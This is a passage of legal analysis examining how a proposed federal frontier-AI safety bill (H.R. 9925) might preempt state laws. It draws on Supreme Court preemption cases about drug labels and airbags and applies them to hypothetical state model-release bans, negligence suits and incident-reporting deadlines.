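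Section 8 adds a power to stop a model altogether. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would run as follows:

- The Secretary could start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. It would last at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent.
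- The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request.
- A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days, although the Secretary could renew it on a new finding.
- Only the federal courts in Washington, D.C. could review a final order, apart from an appeal to the Supreme Court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day.

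The bill regulates in detail a subject that clearly bears on national security, since the catastrophic risks it covers include help with nuclear and biological weapons. A developer could fairly compare its rules to the registration system in *Hines*.

The rest of the bill makes that comparison harder to draw. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A Congress that wanted the states out of the field would be unlikely to give them this role. But developers could reasonably respond that the bill limits the role. A state would normally have to notify the federal government before suing, and a federal suit over the same violations would pause the state's suit. In the Arizona case, the Court treated the limited arrest powers that Congress had given state officers as a reason to reject broader ones.

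The savings provisions in section 9 also favor the states, but mainly as evidence of what Congress intended. They begin "Nothing in this section", so they limit what section 9 displaces but do not directly limit what a court might infer from the rest of the Act. Still, Congress would have listed what states lose and what they keep, and a court would need a good reason to add a whole field to the list of what they lose. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes section 9 as matching preemption to the "governance functions the Act occupies", which it lists as transparency, auditing and incident reporting.

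A provision about lawsuits supports the same conclusion. The bill would protect licensed verification organizations from nearly all state and federal claims over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, but it gives developers no such protection. As in *Silkwood*, Congress seems to have assumed that injured people could still sue the company responsible. Because safety is a traditional state concern, a developer arguing that federal law occupies the field may still have to overcome the presumption against preemption, even if the presumption plays no part in interpreting section 9.

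A court would probably not find that the Act occupied the whole field of frontier AI safety. It might find that the Act occupied the three subjects in section 9, but that would add little to the clause itself. It would matter most in the dispute over the word "new". If a court read "new" to spare SB 53, a developer could still argue field preemption, but it would have to explain why Congress had spared the law in one section and displaced it in the others without saying so.

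### A state ban on releasing a dangerous model

Suppose the bill became law, and a state then banned the release of a particular model because its officials believed the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Suppose also that the Secretary of Commerce had issued no order against the model.

Section 9 may not cover the ban, because the ban does not require the developer to disclose anything, submit to an audit or report an incident. But the auditing provision does cover any requirement that a developer obtain "approval" as a condition of release or hand over a model for assessment. So the state could not demand the model for testing, and would have to rely on evidence such as published reports. If the state offered to lift the ban once its own experts were satisfied, a court might well treat that as an approval requirement.

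The developer would also point out that the exception for deployers and users does not let states impose obligations on developers about releasing models, which suggests that Congress did not expect states to control releases. The state could reply that this condition only narrows an exception, which matters only for laws that section 9 would otherwise displace.

Even if section 9 did not cover the ban, the ban could still be preempted. The preemption clause in the 1986 immigration act did not mention penalties on workers, but the Supreme Court still struck down Arizona's penalty on workers. A court would have to define the field. If the field is catastrophic risk from frontier models, the ban falls within it, because the state's stated reason for the ban is safety. The state also could not rely on Virginia's argument that it was regulating an earlier stage, since section 8 covers a model's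 development as well as its release.

The state's best argument is the wording of section 8. It sets out the "exclusive means" by which federal departments, agencies and officials, including the President, may restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and it does not mention states. The 1931 warehouse amendment, by contrast, made federal authority over licensed operators exclusive, which shut out every other regulator. Under that Act, a federal license also entitled an operator to do business without regard to state law. H.R. 9925 would require large developers to register and pay a fee, but registration would not certify that a model was safe to release.

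A more cautious state could forbid businesses within its borders to use the model, without regulating the developer. That fits the exception for deployers and users much better. But if the state's aim was plainly to keep the developer from releasing the model there, the court would have to decide whether a state may regulate something within its power in order to control something outside it, the question that divided the justices in the Virginia uranium case.

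The state would probably win on field preemption. The developer has a stronger argument under obstacle preemption, which does not depend on how wide the field is. It could argue that Congress gave the Secretary the job of weighing a model's dangers, with deadlines and a hearing to protect the developer, and that a state ban without those protections would interfere with that process.

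## Conflict preemption: when a state rule clashes with a federal one

A developer challenging a state's release ban could also argue that the ban conflicts with an existing federal law, either because it is impossible to comply with both or because the ban obstructs the federal law's purposes. Many of the leading cases involve injured people suing manufacturers, because a jury verdict can in effect hold a manufacturer to a stricter safety standard than the one a federal agency set.

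### Two cases about drug labels

Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic in April 2000 with a migraine. A physician assistant gave her Phenergan, Wyeth's antinausea drug, by injecting it straight into a vein, a method called IV push. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her right hand and then her forearm. The label warned that Phenergan could cause gangrene if it entered an artery, but it didn't specifically warn about IV push. Giving the drug through an intravenous drip would have almost eliminated the danger. A Vermont jury put her damages at $7.4 million.

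In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that it could not have changed the label because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the exact text. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument by 6 votes to 3. A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's approval to change a label, but it can add a stronger warning as soon as it applies to the FDA, which reviews the change afterwards. Wyeth replied that this exception covered only new information. The Court answered that a new analysis of old data counted, and Levine had shown that at least 20 earlier injections had ended in gangrene and amputation.

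The FDA might still have rejected a stronger warning. But the Court would not find impossibility without "clear evidence" that the agency would have done so, and Wyeth had none. Justice Alito objected in dissent that the jury had overruled the FDA's judgment that the drug was safe as labeled. He also noted that the physician assistant had ignored at least six warnings already on the label.

Wyeth also relied on the preamble to a 2006 labeling rule, in which the FDA declared that federal drug law set both a floor and a ceiling, so its approval of a label preempted conflicting state law. The Court gave this no weight. When the FDA proposed the rule in 2000, it had said the rule would not preempt state law. It then changed its mind without letting the states comment, after decades of treating state lawsuits as a useful addition to its own work. The Court said the weight of such an opinion depends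 on how thorough, consistent and persuasive it is. The FTC's proposed statement on AI outputs would probably face a similar test.

Two years later, the makers of generic drugs won a similar case, *Pliva v. Mensing* (2011). Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy had developed a neurological movement disorder after taking the generic form of Reglan, a stomach drug, and they sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers answered that federal law required them to use the same label as the brand-name drug (Faegre Drinker, 2011). The U.S. Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that federal law preempted the suits.

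Federal law preempted the claims even though the generic manufacturers could have asked the FDA to arrange a stronger label. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Strengthens Preemption Defense for Manufacturers* (2011) describes the test as whether a manufacturer can "unilaterally comply" with both laws, which it cannot do if it needs someone else's permission. As a result, a patient's right to sue over a poor warning can depend on whether the pharmacist supplied the brand-name drug or the generic.

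### The missing airbag

In 1992 Alexis Geier drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was seriously injured. She was wearing her seatbelt, but the car had no airbag, and she sued Honda for negligent design. Honda could have satisfied both federal law and the duty she claimed by putting an airbag in every car, so impossibility preemption did not apply. The Supreme Court still ruled 5–4 for Honda in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000, available on FindLaw).

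The Court relied on the history of the federal rule. The Department of Transportation wanted cars to have passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seatbelts, which protect people without their having to do anything. In the early 1970s it had let manufacturers use a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants buckled up. The public disliked the device so much that Congress barred the department from requiring it. When the department wrote its 1984 rule, it feared a similar backlash against airbags, which were expensive and could injure children.

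It therefore rejected an all-airbag rule and let manufacturers choose among devices. It hoped a mix would show which devices worked best and give the industry time to develop better ones. It also phased in the passive-restraint requirement, so only 10 percent of a manufacturer's cars needed a passive restraint in the first year. A state rule requiring an airbag in every 1987 Accord would have defeated both the mix and the phase-in.

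Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought the department had set a minimum and would have welcomed more airbags. The rule gave extra credit for airbags, counting each car that had one as one and a half cars. The majority replied that the department did not need to cap airbags, because the practical threat to the mix was that manufacturers would install too few.

Geier could also point to a savings clause in the federal auto safety statute, under which complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law." The Court held that this clause kept lawsuits like hers out of the statute's express preemption clause, so people could still sue where a federal standard was only a minimum. But the savings clause did not protect a lawsuit that actually conflicted with a federal standard.

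The Court limited this ruling eleven years later. Thanh Williamson had died in a head-on collision in 2002. Her aisle seat in a Mazda minivan had only a lap belt, while two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. A later version of the same federal rule let manufacturers install either kind of belt in that seat, so Mazda argued that a lawsuit could not take away that choice.

In *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America* (2011), all eight participating justices of the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the family. The department had believed that shoulder belts were safer and that people would wear them, and it was not seeking a mix of belt types. It left the choice open because it thought that requiring shoulder belts in those seats would not be worth the cost. The Court pointed out that many safety rules rest on this kind of judgment, and that if it were enough to block lawsuits,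 an agency could hardly ever set a standard that was only a minimum.

When Congress has not said whether a federal standard is a floor or a ceiling, much depends on why the regulator did not require more. If the regulator wanted variety, a stricter state rule would defeat its plan, so courts will treat the standard as a ceiling. The standard is a floor if the regulator only thought that more protection was not worth requiring, or if it never seriously considered the extra protection, as the Vermont courts found about IV push. The judges in these cases relied on the history of each rule and the agency's explanation at the time, and gave some weight to the government's current view. In Levine's case, they also considered that Congress had passed an express preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but never one for prescription drugs.

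### Justice Thomas's objection

Justice Thomas agreed that Levine should win but wrote separately to reject obstacle preemption altogether. He argued that the Supremacy Clause gives supremacy only to laws made through the constitutional process, in which both houses of Congress pass a bill and present it to the president. Judges looking for a law's purposes rely on legislative history, agency comments and even Congress's failure to act, none of which goes through that process. He added that statutes are often compromises, so a judge who carries a statute's purpose further than its text may give one side more than it won in Congress.

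*Geier* was one of his main examples. Congress had said that the auto safety statute was meant to reduce deaths and injuries, and a duty to install airbags would serve that aim. Congress had also expressly preserved common-law liability. The majority had found a competing purpose, variety, in the department's comments on its own rule.

The majority in *Geier* had already replied to this kind of objection. It wrote that without some protection for a law's aims, courts would let the law "defeat its own objectives." Every manufacturer could have obeyed a state airbag rule without breaking the federal one, but the department would then have lost the variety it was trying to create.

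Thomas has a partial answer, because he also doubted that physical impossibility is the right test. Suppose federal law gives people a right to do something and state law forbids it. They can obey both laws by not doing it, but the laws still contradict each other, and a court could resolve that contradiction from the text alone. In some cases, though, judges would still have to decide whether a rule that permits several devices gives manufacturers a right to choose among them or just does not require a particular one.

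Thomas's objection seems strongest when a judge has to infer a statute's purpose from an agency's commentary, and weaker when the purpose is clear from the statute's design. It does not always favor the states. Thomas wrote the opinion that stopped Mensing's and Demahy's lawsuits, because he thought federal drug rules directly conflicted with the state duty to warn.

### A negligence suit under the FRONTIER Act

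Because the savings provisions in H.R. 9925 limit only section 9, a state law could still conflict with the rest of the Act. Changing their opening words to "Nothing in this Act" would help the states, but perhaps not enough, since the savings clause in *Geier* was not limited to one section and still did not save the lawsuit. The Court accepted that Congress could choose to tolerate state rules that conflict with federal ones, but saw no sign that Congress had done so. A drafter who wanted that result would have to state it explicitly in the bill.

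Suppose the bill became law, and an attacker then used a frontier model to shut down a hospital network, injuring dozens of patients. The patients sue the developer for negligence, saying it should have checked users' identities before giving them access to the model's hacking abilities. Suppose also that section 9 does not bar the suit.

Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the developer's position would be much like Wyeth's. A large developer would write its own safety framework, review it at least once a year and update it when it saw fit. It would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days, but it would not need anyone's approval, so it could have added identity checks at any time. The largest developers might point out that a licensed verification organization had found their frameworks adequate. That would not prove impossibility,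 since even the FDA's approval of a label did not show that the agency would have refused a stronger one.

An emergency order under section 8 could make it impossible for a developer to comply with both federal and state law. The Secretary of Commerce could use such an order to restrict a model unless the developer used specified safeguards. If the order required the developer to keep a record of every request, for example, a jury could not hold the developer negligent for failing to delete those records.

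If Congress amended the bill to require the Commerce Department's approval before developers changed their safeguards, the patients' claim would probably fail under *PLIVA*. The developer could have asked for permission to add identity checks, but it could not have added them on its own. The patients would do better if the law let developers strengthen safeguards first and seek approval afterwards, as the FDA lets brand-name manufacturers do with warnings. A strict approval system could therefore leave injured people with fewer rights than a loose one, and a developer worried about lawsuits might prefer the strict system.

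Next, suppose that developers could change their safeguards freely, but a Commerce Department rule deliberately let them choose whether to check identities, monitor how people used their models, or train the models to refuse dangerous requests. The department explained that nobody yet knew which method worked best, and that it wanted developers to try different ones so it could compare the results. A verdict that every developer should have checked identities would undermine that plan, much as an airbag requirement would have in 1987. If the department had said only that identity checks cost too much to require, the suit could go ahead under *Williamson*.

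The patients could point out that the bill tells the department to set "minimum requirements" for frameworks, which suggests that state law can demand more. That may not be enough, because the auto safety statute also defined a safety standard as a minimum standard, and Honda still won. But the patients could also narrow their claim. The Court left open whether someone could sue over a particular car whose unusual design made an airbag necessary. The patients could argue that this one model was so good at hacking that it needed identity checks, whatever other developers did. A verdict on that narrower ground would leave most of the department's experiment intact.

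The same reasoning applies to the state release ban. If the Secretary had never examined the model, the absence of a federal order would not be a decision that the model was safe, and the developer's obstacle argument would be fairly weak. The argument would be much stronger if the Secretary had suspended the model and later lifted the suspension. Section 8 requires the Secretary to lift an order once the developer has met the order's conditions or the danger has passed, so a state that kept the model off the market because of the same danger would contradict a specific federal decision.

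### Reporting deadlines without an express clause

Section 9 addresses incident reports directly, so to see what conflict preemption alone would do, suppose Congress passed the bill without that section. Section 4 would require a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. New York also allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days, so a developer could meet all three deadlines by filing with the department and both states within 72 hours.

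If New York cut its deadline to 24 hours, a developer could still comply with both laws. The federal deadline is the latest time for a report, and nothing in section 4 stops a developer from reporting sooner. The developer could file with New York on the first day and with the federal department on the third, though this would mean more work, possibly at the worst moment. Complying with both would be impossible if federal law also barred developers from telling anyone else about an incident until the department had reviewed it.

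To show an obstacle, the developer would need evidence that the 72 hours served a purpose that faster state reports would defeat. The bill offers a little evidence in its 24-hour deadline for telling law enforcement about incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer could argue that Congress considered a shorter deadline and deliberately kept it for emergencies. This would be more convincing if Congress had rejected a general 24-hour deadline because early reports were often wrong, or because developers needed the time to contain a breach. If Congress had merely wanted to spare developers some work, a court would be more likely to treat the 72 hours as a floor. New York could respond that the bill lets state attorneys general receive the federal reports, so Congress evidently did not object to states knowing about incidents.

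A state would run a greater risk by publishing the reports. Section 4 requires the department to limit access to staff who need to know. If New York posted each report as it arrived, an attacker might learn of a security flaw before the developer had fixed it, and developers might become less candid in their federal reports too. The confidentiality rule applies only to the department, so publication would not directly violate it. But a court could well find that immediate publication defeated the purpose of a confidential reporting system. New York could avoid most of that risk by keeping the reports confidential, at least until the developer had fixed the problem.
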